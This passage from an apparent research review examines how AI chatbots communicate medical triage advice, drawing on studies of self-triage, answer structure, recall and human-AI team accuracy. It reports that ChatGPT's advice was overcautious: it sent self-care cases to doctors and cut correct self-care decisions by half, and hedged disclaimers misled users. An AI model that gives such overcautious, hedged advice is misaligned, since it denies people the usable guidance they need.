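Clear instructions helped only partly. The researchers told six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, not to assume anything they couldn't observe and not to move on early, but on average 47.5% of replies still contained an error. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o did most of the marking, and its judgments of whether a reply contained any error matched those of human reviewers about 84% of the time.

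### Three ways to handle a missing fact

When a fact is missing, an assistant can ask for it before giving any advice, give a provisional answer and ask, or give a conditional answer that the user can apply without writing back. For the man with the headache, these might be:

- Ask first: "How long did the pain take to reach its worst?"
- Answer provisionally and ask: "This could be serious, so plan on going to hospital. How long did the pain take to reach its worst?"
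- Answer conditionally: "If the pain reached its worst within a minute, go to hospital now. If it built up slowly, rest at home and go in if it gets worse."

The best choice depends partly on how many users leave after the first reply, as happened in more than half of the conversations in HealthChat-11K. To see why, return to the earlier example, in which a missed case counts as a loss of 100, and suppose people who leave without advice stay at home while everyone else follows the advice they have. Suppose also that people who apply the condition themselves, with nobody to correct their misunderstandings, recognise only 70% of serious cases, compared with 90% when the assistant asks.

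| Policy | Expected cost if everyone replies | Expected cost if half leave after the first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 0.98 | 2.99 |
| Answer provisionally and ask | 0.98 | 2.86 |
| Answer conditionally | 1.98 | 1.98 |

On these invented figures, asking is better if nearly everyone replies, and the conditional answer is better once more than about a quarter of users leave. The assistant can also combine them by stating the condition and then asking the question. If half of the users leave, the combination gives a loss of 1.48, which is lower than for any of the three options alone.

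Asking questions before giving advice has the best evidence that people will answer them, since everyone in the first Google study did. It suits symptoms with many possible causes, where an early answer would be a guess. It is a poor choice when the user has already described an emergency, because questions delay the advice. It can also irritate people who asked something simple. In another Google study, people who preferred the standard model generally thought their questions needed little narrowing down.

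A provisional answer gives impatient users something immediately, but people may then miss the question below it, as most participants did in the second Google study. It also commits the model to an early view, and Laban and Hayashi's results suggest that the model may be slow to abandon it. The example above assumes that the provisional answer is cautious. If the assistant instead says "It's probably a hangover, but how quickly did it start?", everyone who leaves the conversation at that point stays at home, and they are no safer than if the assistant had asked the question first.

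The experts in the Mohs study asked for clarification in only 4 of their 171 reference replies. In 36 they described something so that the patient could identify it, in 5 they gave a condition for the patient to check, and in most of the rest they simply answered the question. Descriptions and conditions suit wound care because patients can look at the dressing in front of them. A condition is harder to apply when it contains an ambiguous word, and a reply with ten conditions would leave the user to sort through them alone.

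Bali and colleagues suggest choosing a reply based on who can establish the missing fact. If the assistant knows the fact, it should answer. If the user can judge it, the assistant should describe what to look for. If the user can report it precisely, such as by reading out a label, the assistant should ask. If neither can find out, the assistant should say so and direct the user to someone who can. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) also treats deferring as an option, along with deciding and asking. If the man woke up with the headache and can't say how quickly it began, asking again won't help. Given the penalties used here, the assistant should send him to be examined.

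## Stating the conclusion so that the user can act on it

An assistant that has asked good questions and reached the right conclusion still has to communicate it to the user. Researchers can study this step on its own by showing people a finished answer without a conversation. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 600 people in Germany who had no professional medical training. Half saw an answer from ChatGPT, and the other half saw a results screen from Ada, a symptom-assessment app that asks fixed or branching questions about symptoms and returns a recommendation.

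Each participant read one of 27 posts by real people who were deciding whether to seek care, and chose emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. They then saw the answer from ChatGPT or Ada and chose again. The researchers gave ChatGPT the complete post with a standard question about how urgent it was. For Ada, three people entered the symptoms separately and the researchers used the majority result. Participants typed nothing, so they could not leave anything out.

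Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among people who saw Ada's result, but went from 54.8% to 54.2% among those who saw ChatGPT's answer. Ada alone got 19 of the 27 cases right (70%), so seeing its result closed about two-thirds of the 17-point gap between Ada and unaided participants. In the Oxford trial, using the models closed none of the gap on disposition, the choice of what level of care to seek.

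### Why Ada helped and ChatGPT did not

The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many people were right in each kind of case. The groups had 301 and 299 members (a figure of 209 in the paper's text is a misprint).

| Care the case needed | Ada, before | Ada, after | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
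| Doctor's appointment | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 |
| Self-care | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 |
| All cases | 160 of 301 | 194 of 301 | 164 of 299 | 162 of 299 |

Of the 34 additional correct decisions in the Ada group, 29 came from cases that needed no doctor. In the ChatGPT group, the number of people who correctly chose self-care fell by half. More people recognised the emergencies after seeing an answer from either tool, but so few had an emergency case that these increases could be due to chance.

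The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT's advice was too cautious. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, had already given five language models, including GPT-4, the 45 cases from which the trial drew its 27. The models were right on 95% of the cases that needed a doctor's appointment but only 6% of the self-care cases. Twelve symptom-assessment apps got 47% of the self-care cases right, and laypeople got 35%. Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, report that all five models got the same nine of the 45 cases wrong.

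If everyone in the ChatGPT group had followed the recommendation of an average model in that earlier test, about 55% would have been right, compared with 54.8% before they saw the answer. This estimate is rough, because it averages five models and the earlier test worded the request differently. But it suggests that stating the same recommendation more clearly would hardly have raised the group's score. Sending every case to a doctor would have been right 52% of the time.

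Trust may also have played a part. The researchers interviewed 24 other people, who used one of the two systems while thinking aloud. Some assumed that Ada's data was reliable because Ada was an approved medical device, and thought ChatGPT's data was too general to rely on. In the trial, 27% of people changed their decision after seeing Ada's result, compared with 17% after seeing ChatGPT's answer. But this difference may not reflect trust, which the trial did not measure. Someone who had already chosen a doctor's appointment would have no reason to change that decision if ChatGPT recommended the same thing.

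The two answers also looked different. Ada lists one to five possible conditions and separately recommends how urgently to seek care, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*. *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders* reports that it also gives a probability for each condition. ChatGPT wrote prose without numbers. To measure how much layout matters, researchers would have to show participants the same recommendation in both layouts, telling some that it came from Ada and others that it came from ChatGPT.

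The good result may not apply to other apps either. Kopka and colleagues chose Ada because it had done well in earlier tests. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that the accuracy of such apps ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%.

The interviews show more clearly than the trial what people do with an answer. Several people felt overwhelmed by the number of possible diagnoses and decided to see a doctor quickly so they could stop weighing them. One had been fairly sure that a case was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Another got to the fifth condition on Ada's list, a broken ankle, read that it applied to 4 in 100 people, and said, "Well then, I'll go with the most likely."

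### How a correct answer gets missed

Suppose the man with the headache has told a chatbot everything it needs. The pain reached its worst within a minute, his neck is stiff and he feels sick. The chatbot replies with this invented answer:

> I'm sorry you're going through this. Headaches after a night out are very common and usually come from dehydration, poor sleep or alcohol. Other possible causes include migraine, tension-type headache, cluster headache, meningitis and, in rare cases, subarachnoid haemorrhage. Drinking water, resting in a dark room and taking a painkiller may help. A stiff neck can come from sleeping awkwardly, but it can also indicate meningeal irritation. If your symptoms are severe, unusual or getting worse, it may be a good idea to seek medical attention. I'm not a doctor, and this is no substitute for professional advice.

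Each sentence is defensible, and the answer contains both the right diagnosis and a suggestion to seek help. Under the Oxford trial's scoring, it would have counted as mentioning a relevant condition, but the man could still read it and go to bed instead of seeking help.

One reason is that the causes are listed roughly from common to rare, so the haemorrhage comes last. That order helps someone who wants to know what he probably has, but the man needs to know what to do, and for that a small chance of a haemorrhage matters more than a large chance of a hangover. The interviewee who dismissed the broken ankle made a reasonable choice from a list that was in the wrong order for the decision.

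The advice to seek help is also hard to find and hard to apply. It comes after the advice about water and a dark room, and it depends on whether his symptoms are "severe, unusual or getting worse". His pain peaked within a minute and has stayed the same since, so he may conclude that it isn't getting worse. One of Kopka's interviewees complained that a very similar sentence from ChatGPT belonged in a guidebook, and said the program should have responded to the symptoms it had been given.

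Cautious wording can reassure people when it should make them doubt. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot answers about five common complaints and asked them to rate each one. Some answers sounded confident and others tentative, and five were wrong. The wrong answer that fooled the most people said that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water. 36% called it accurate, while only 11% accepted another wrong answer, which flatly stated that heartburn is never dangerous.

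The other tentative wrong answer, about chest pain, fooled 27%. The three confident wrong answers fooled between 11% and 22%. With only five wrong answers about different complaints, the wording may not explain the difference, but the pattern is a reason not to rely on "probably" to make people careful. Participants barely seemed to notice the hedging. When they rated how confident the ten accurate answers sounded, the confident ones averaged 5.4 out of 7 and the tentative ones 5.3.

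Disclaimers did little better. Half of the participants said they would seek a second opinion after an accurate answer about a rash, compared with 89% after the dismissive heartburn answer. Both answers came with disclaimers, so the participants were probably reacting to the advice itself. Telling the man with the headache "I'm not a doctor" doesn't help him decide whether to go to bed or call an ambulance.

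Finally, he may not know that a "subarachnoid haemorrhage" is a bleed around the brain, or understand from "meningeal irritation" that his neck has anything to do with his head. An interviewee in Kopka's study similarly complained that ChatGPT used technical terms without knowing who was reading. A model can easily explain a term in a few words, but it has to do so where the term affects the decision.

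### Whether people can tell a good answer from a poor one

A badly organised answer would do less harm if users could judge its content for themselves. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with 150 medical questions that people had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer them. GPT-3, an early language model, answered the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of its answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

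In one experiment, 96 laypeople each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. Physicians had judged whether the AI answers were accurate. The laypeople called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI answers (3.85 on a five-point scale) as the accurate ones (4.00).

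This may be partly because participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, which were brief and often untidy. When someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and explained why. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". That answer is smoother and sounds careful, but it leaves the person wrongly believing that the surgery might help.

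However, the physicians may have labeled the AI's answers too harshly. They knew the answers came from AI, and when three of them also rated doctors' answers, they scored the AI's much lower. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference between the two. The "low accuracy" label also covered answers that most of the physicians had marked as "maybe" accurate. Laypeople who accepted low-accuracy answers were therefore not always accepting something dangerous.

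Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey seem to have been much better judges. Between 62% and 87% of them called each accurate answer accurate, and no more than 36% believed any one wrong answer. But the wrong answers came from a model that had been asked to write them, and most were crude mistakes about familiar complaints. GPT-3 made its mistakes while answering real questions. People may well notice the mistake in an answer that says to ignore chest pain, but miss a mistake about an unfamiliar operation. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which answers were accurate themselves, without a clinician's review, and all participants saw the answers in the same order.

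Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so laypeople have fewer clues for judging an answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and urgency, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

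The ChatGPT answers that physicians judged more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The evidence is weak, since there were only ten lay raters, most of them in their twenties. But it suggests that developers who make answers more complete to satisfy medical reviewers may make them less useful to the people who asked. Putting important qualifications after the advice is a better remedy than leaving them out.

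### How much people remember

Doctors have a similar problem with spoken advice. Roy Kessels wrote in a 2003 review that patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of what medical staff tell them, and writers often repeat this figure. The range is wide because the studies differ in what they count and whom they ask. *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* repeats the figure but does not confirm it in its own patients, who each had a single health problem. Even so, when a doctor gave four instructions, the patient was almost certain to forget one or two.

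Patients leaving an emergency department remembered less. In *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, they could repeat an average of 10.3 of their doctor's statements straight afterwards, or 27.8% of the total, which means the doctors made about 37 statements. Patients don't need to remember all of them, but the ten they remember may not include the most important ones.

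The more statements people hear, the less likely they are to remember them all. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* summarises early research on this, including work by the psychologist Philip Ley. Of patients who heard two statements, 81.8% remembered everything, compared with 3.0% of those who heard seven or more.

A longer list gives people more chances to forget something, but that explains only part of the fall in recall. If patients remember each statement independently, an 81.8% chance of remembering both of two statements means a 90% chance for each, and about half of patients would remember all of seven (0.90⁷ = 0.48). For only 3% to remember all seven, the chance for each must have dropped to about 61%. The drop would be smaller if many patients heard far more than seven statements, and patients who are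 told more may also be more ill or more frightened. Still, each extra statement seems to make the others easier to forget, so even a true sentence about cluster headache may make the user more likely to forget the rest of the advice.

People also remember advice nobody gave them. *Maximizing benefits from evidence-based psychological treatments* cites a study in which a quarter of patients recalled recommendations their doctor had never made. A doctor who only asks "Do you understand?" would not discover this, because these patients would say yes.

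These figures do not apply directly to a chatbot, because its answer stays on the screen and users can reread what they forget. But they have to know that something is worth rereading, and participants in the Oxford trial didn't always notice the diagnosis in the first place. Written advice also depends on memory when it concerns something that may happen later. A warning to go to hospital if a fever lasts three days is useful only if the parent remembers it on the third day.

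Developers still have a reason to keep answers long. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that patients often appreciate the extra detail in AI answers, which tend to be longer than doctors'. A company that adjusts its model to users' ratings could therefore produce answers that people like but can't act on.

Ley's remedy was to announce each category of information before giving it. A doctor might say, "First I'll tell you what is wrong, then what treatment you need, and then what you must do yourself," and repeat each heading on reaching it. Patients in his experiments remembered more when doctors did this. In a written answer, short headings can serve the same purpose. A preview would be a mistake in an emergency, though, because it would delay the instruction to call an ambulance.

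### Writing the answer

All this suggests an order for stating a conclusion:

1. What to do, and by when.
2. The main reason, in terms of what the user has described.
3. The other possibilities, ranked by what they would require the user to do.
4. What would change the advice, and what would not.
5. A question that checks whether the user has understood.

The order as a whole is a proposal. Applied to the man with the headache, it might produce this:

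> Call an ambulance now. Don't drive yourself, and don't wait to see whether the pain passes. You said the pain reached its worst within a minute and your neck is stiff. Together, these can mean bleeding around the brain, which only a hospital can rule out. It could also be meningitis, a dangerous infection that needs the same urgent help. It may turn out to be a migraine or a hangover, but you can't tell that at home. You still need to go even if the pain eases or a painkiller helps. If you become drowsy or confused, or one side of your body feels weak, call again and say so. If anyone is with you, show them this message. What are you going to do now?

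The new answer is about as long as the old one, but a man who stops reading after four words has the part he needs. The closest test of this with AI advice is Kopka's trial, in which Ada showed its recommendation on urgency separately from its list of conditions. Because Ada also gave different advice, the trial can't show how much the separation helped. The rest of the case for putting the action first comes from research on what patients remember and from common sense.

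The second paragraph repeats the man's facts back to him. Kopka's interviewees said that they trusted an answer more when it responded to details they had given, and that they wanted to know how the system had reached its recommendation. Repeating the facts also gives him another chance to correct them. The risk is that people may find a wrong answer just as convincing as a right one when it quotes their own words.

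A reliable number, if the model has one, can strengthen the reason. Natural frequencies, which count people from a single starting group, are usually easier to understand than percentages. In the previous section's example, 90% of people whose headache has a serious cause say yes when asked whether it came on suddenly, and many people would conclude that a yes means a 90% chance of something serious. Counting people makes that mistake less likely. Of 1,000 people with such a headache, 140 say yes, and 45 of those, or about one in three, have a serious cause.

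Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people solve problems of this kind correctly much more often when the information comes as natural frequencies. They used written problems, not a chatbot. A user doesn't need to do the calculation, so the assistant can say "about one in three people with a headache like yours". Some of Kopka's interviewees found Ada's figures helpful. But the person who read "4 out of 100" and moved on to the most likely condition shows what can happen when a number comes without an explanation. In the earlier example, a one in 20 chance was enough to justify going to hospital, and few people would guess that without being told. The rewritten answer gives no number because a model shouldn't invent one when it has no sound estimate.

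The alternatives come third, sorted by what the man should do about them. Meningitis comes first because it is also a reason to call an ambulance. Migraine and hangover would be reasons to stay at home, so the answer mentions them only to explain why he shouldn't act on them. It shouldn't leave them out, because he probably already suspects a hangover, and Kopka's interviewees had trouble with advice that contradicted their beliefs without addressing them.

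The fourth paragraph is the safety net, which tells the user when to seek further care. Doctors often tell patients to come back "if it gets worse", which leaves them to decide what counts as worse. One of the doctors on HealthTap instead gave the parent of a three-month-old with a cough specific signs that can be checked without medical knowledge. If the baby fed vigorously and was as active as usual, things were probably fine. If the baby fed less, or struggled to breathe after its nose had been cleared, it needed an examination soon.

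In an emergency, saying what would not change the advice matters at least as much. Otherwise, the man may take a painkiller, feel a little better and cancel the ambulance.

The closing question is a written version of teach-back, in which doctors ask patients to restate the plan in their own words, then re-explain anything the patients got wrong. Doctors usually present it as a check on their own explanation, so that patients don't feel tested. If the man says he'll lie down for an hour first, the message has failed and the assistant can try again. The evidence for teach-back comes from consultations, where the patient is still in the room. Many chatbot users leave after one reply, so the message has to work even if the user never answers the question. It must also be short enough not to delay the call.

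The same order works for cases that need no doctor, where ChatGPT's answers did the most harm in Kopka's trial. If the headache had built up slowly and the man had no danger signs, the answer might begin "Stay at home tonight, drink water and rest." It could then advise him to phone his doctor if the headache is still there the next evening, and to go to hospital if his neck becomes stiff or he can't stop vomiting.

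A clear safety net may also allow an assistant to be less cautious. On the scale used earlier, hospital becomes the better advice once the chance of a serious cause passes 4.8%. Suppose the safety net brings half of the missed cases to hospital before any harm occurs. The harm from a missed case then averages 50 instead of 100, against 5 for a needless visit, and the threshold rises to 9.1% (5/55), so more people can safely stay at home. This doesn't apply to a suspected brain bleed, which can kill before the patient notices any change.

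The man who stays at home can answer "What are you going to do now?" without having understood the advice, because he was going to bed anyway. The assistant should instead ask what would make him go to hospital.

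## When people follow the model's advice and when they override it

People using a model for advice can ignore a clear message that is right, such as one telling them to call an ambulance, or follow a clear message that is wrong. How well they and the model do together depends on how often they make each mistake.

Let m be the probability that the model's advice is right. Let a be the probability that the person decides correctly when the advice is right, and r the probability that they decide correctly when it is wrong. Then

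team accuracy = m·a + (1 − m)·r

Here a measures uptake, and r measures how well people withstand bad advice. The team beats the model only if the person rescues more of its errors than they lose of its correct answers:

(1 − m)·r > m·(1 − a)

Suppose the model is right in 92 of 100 cases. A person who corrects all eight of its errors will do better than the model alone only if they wrongly override fewer than eight of its 92 correct answers, which means keeping over 91.3% of them. Nobody catches every error, and a person who corrects 30% of them must keep over 97.4% of the correct answers.

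Now suppose the model is right in only 60 of 100 cases, slightly more often than the models in the Oxford trial were right about the level of care. A person who catches 30% of its errors corrects 12 cases, and does better than the model alone if they also keep more than 80% of its correct advice. The same person can therefore do better than a mediocre model but worse than a good one.

Trusting the model more can't make a person using it more accurate than the model alone. Suppose someone working alone is right 70% of the time, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. If they follow a model that is right 92% of the time in a random half of cases, they will be right 81% of the time. Following it more often brings them closer to 92% but never above it. To beat the model, they have to recognise at least some of the cases in which it is wrong.

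### Trials with doctors

Doctors in these trials read the full case themselves, so a lay user forgetting to mention symptoms can't explain why they do worse than a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other half and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

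These percentages are shares of the points on a marking scheme, so they don't mean that GPT-4 diagnosed 92% of the cases correctly. Doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 of the 19 points. This scoring gives a model that fills in every box an advantage over a doctor in a hurry. The model's score also came from just three runs through the six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and Goh and colleagues suggest that training them to write better ones might help.

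The same group found, by contrast, that doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone when the question was what to do next. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), 92 doctors worked on five cases that had no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it scored 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The marking scheme gave points for every reasonable answer, and nobody would list them all, so the low scores don't indicate poor care. It also took no points off for wrong answers, so some of the gain from using GPT-4 may have come from writing more. Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case.

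In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the six diagnostic cases with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. The doctors pasted the whole case into the model, which removed most of the differences in prompting. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other answered first and then pasted in their answers along with the case. The model could then compare the doctor's opinion with its own and criticise each diagnosis.

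Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after, though part of that gain may come from taking a second look at the case. The model alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier trial to the new way of working together. That is plausible, but their doctors were also more used to chatbots.

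The model was also a less independent second opinion when it had seen the doctor's diagnoses, which makes its agreement weak evidence that the doctor was right. The researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but in a sample of 29 such cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them.

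### Counting both kinds of mistake

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026), a study of skin disease, provides every number in the formula. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them, and could change their own. The researchers generated CORA's answers beforehand, so the physicians' prompts couldn't affect them.

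The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also show what happened to each of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473, of which 467 stayed right | 48, of which 31 stayed right |
| Wrong | 171, of which 110 became right | 44, of which none became right |

CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (m = 87.5%). The physicians ended up right in 577 of those 644 (a = 89.6%) and in 31 of the 92 that CORA got wrong (r = 33.7%). With r at 33.7%, they would have had to keep more than 95.2% of CORA's correct advice to do better than CORA alone.

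The "false reliance" in the paper's title means giving up a right answer because CORA disagreed, which physicians did 17 times. Much more often, 61 times, they rejected CORA's correct advice when their own answer was wrong. If physicians who were right at first had resisted all of CORA's errors, the group would have scored 84.9%, still less than CORA alone. If they had always known whether to keep their own answer or take CORA's, they would have scored 94.0%, well above CORA alone.

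The physicians followed CORA more often when they thought a citation supported its answer. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched in 76.9% of cases if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 34.0% if they didn't. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These last two figures come from very few decisions. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have called a citation supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

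Following the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But a text about the right disease can appear to support an answer when it doesn't.

The table below compares the four trials. Its last column shows doctors' gain from using the model as a fraction of the model's lead over unaided doctors, or (T − P)/(M − P) in the earlier notation.

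| Trial | Measure | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone | Share of lead delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Median points | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | Mean points | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | Mean points | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, model second | Mean points | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
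| Chanda and colleagues | Right answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

The shares are approximate because several scores have wide margins of error. No group of doctors scored above the model alone, but most gained much more from it than the doctors in the first trial did. The 11% in that trial therefore isn't a fixed limit on how much people can gain from a chatbot.

People who know less about a subject can gain more from a model's advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 77.5% of cases were diagnosed correctly by students with a language model and 32.4% by students without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the rates were 85.3% with the model and zero without it. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a radiology experiment, standard model output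 raised physicians' accuracy by only 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why people give advice too little weight

The physicians who rejected CORA's correct answers were behaving as people usually do with advice. Psychologists have mostly studied this with numbers, which show exactly how far a person moves. Participants make an estimate, see an adviser's estimate and then give a final one. The weight of advice is

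(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and paid them for accuracy. His sample question was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student says 1905 and then learns that another student said 1830. If the student has no reason to think either of them is better informed, they should split the difference, which gives about 1867, close to the correct date of 1869. But students in the experiment gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, which would move this student only to 1885.

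According to Yaniv, people favor their own opinion over an adviser's because they know the reasons for their own but not for the adviser's, which makes their own seem better supported. As this explanation predicts, students who knew more gave advice less weight. Students also gave less weight to advice that was far from their own estimate, which is a problem when an adviser has noticed something serious that the person has missed.

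People also tend to follow advice more when the adviser has a better reputation. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

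People can know how accurate an adviser is and still make poor use of the advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and in one experiment the researchers also told them how accurate they and the adviser were. They still missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained.

In these experiments, people can move their answer partway toward the advice, but many health decisions don't allow that compromise. The man with the headache either calls an ambulance or doesn't. If the advice moves him a third of the way from believing he has a hangover to believing he has a brain bleed, he may well still go to bed as planned.

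### Whether people distrust machines

People's reactions to advice also depend on whether it comes from a machine, but experiments seem to conflict on whether this makes people follow it more or less. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants use business students' application data to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions next to the true results, some saw their own predictions next to the results, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

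People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model was better than they were, but they could see it make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference, for advice from an algorithm over advice from people. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

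The two results are consistent because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiments, too, people who had seen no results chose the model more often than their own judgement. They also found that people preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgement instead of a stranger's. People who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

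A chatbot user usually chooses between the chatbot's advice and their own judgement, and seldom finds out when the chatbot was wrong. That may be why people who used GPT-4o in the Oxford trial were more willing to recommend chatbots afterwards, even though it hadn't improved their decisions. An obvious mistake, such as giving an Australian emergency number to someone in Britain, could instead make a user reject good advice in the same message. This is a guess, because a statistical model that produces a number is quite different from a chatbot that gives reasons for its advice.

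### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers noticed it in aviation, where imperfect automatic guidance made some crews less vigilant. *Black Box Warning* quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who explain that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they have. It also describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false finding of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

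The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% to 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another study, in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. Training does not always prevent these errors, since Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had received lessons in AI literacy.

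Timing may partly explain why people ignore advice in some studies and accept it uncritically in others. Yaniv's students had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while the radiologists saw the suggestion as they formed their opinion. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Chanda's physicians also answered first and made both mistakes. They rejected 36% of the correct advice they needed and gave up 35% of the right answers that CORA contradicted.

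### When a team beats both of its members

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could average results from tests scored differently. On average, human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

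The literature can seem more positive than the Oxford trial, perhaps because teams of people and AI do better than people alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for such teams.

On tasks that involved choosing from a set of options, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.27). They did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (+0.19), although that gain could be chance. Who was better at the start mattered more. Teams beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

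Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, people must have been right in at least 63% of the cases the AI got wrong (0.17/0.27), and in more if they also overrode some of its correct answers. They were barely better than chance at judging the hotel reviews, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a headache is dangerous is usually more like the people judging hotel reviews.

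Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference on average. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this is because participants had no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions where people were given the right answers as they went along. In their reanalysis, teams that received explanations without this feedback fell 0.31 short of the better partner, while teams that received both beat it by 0.30.

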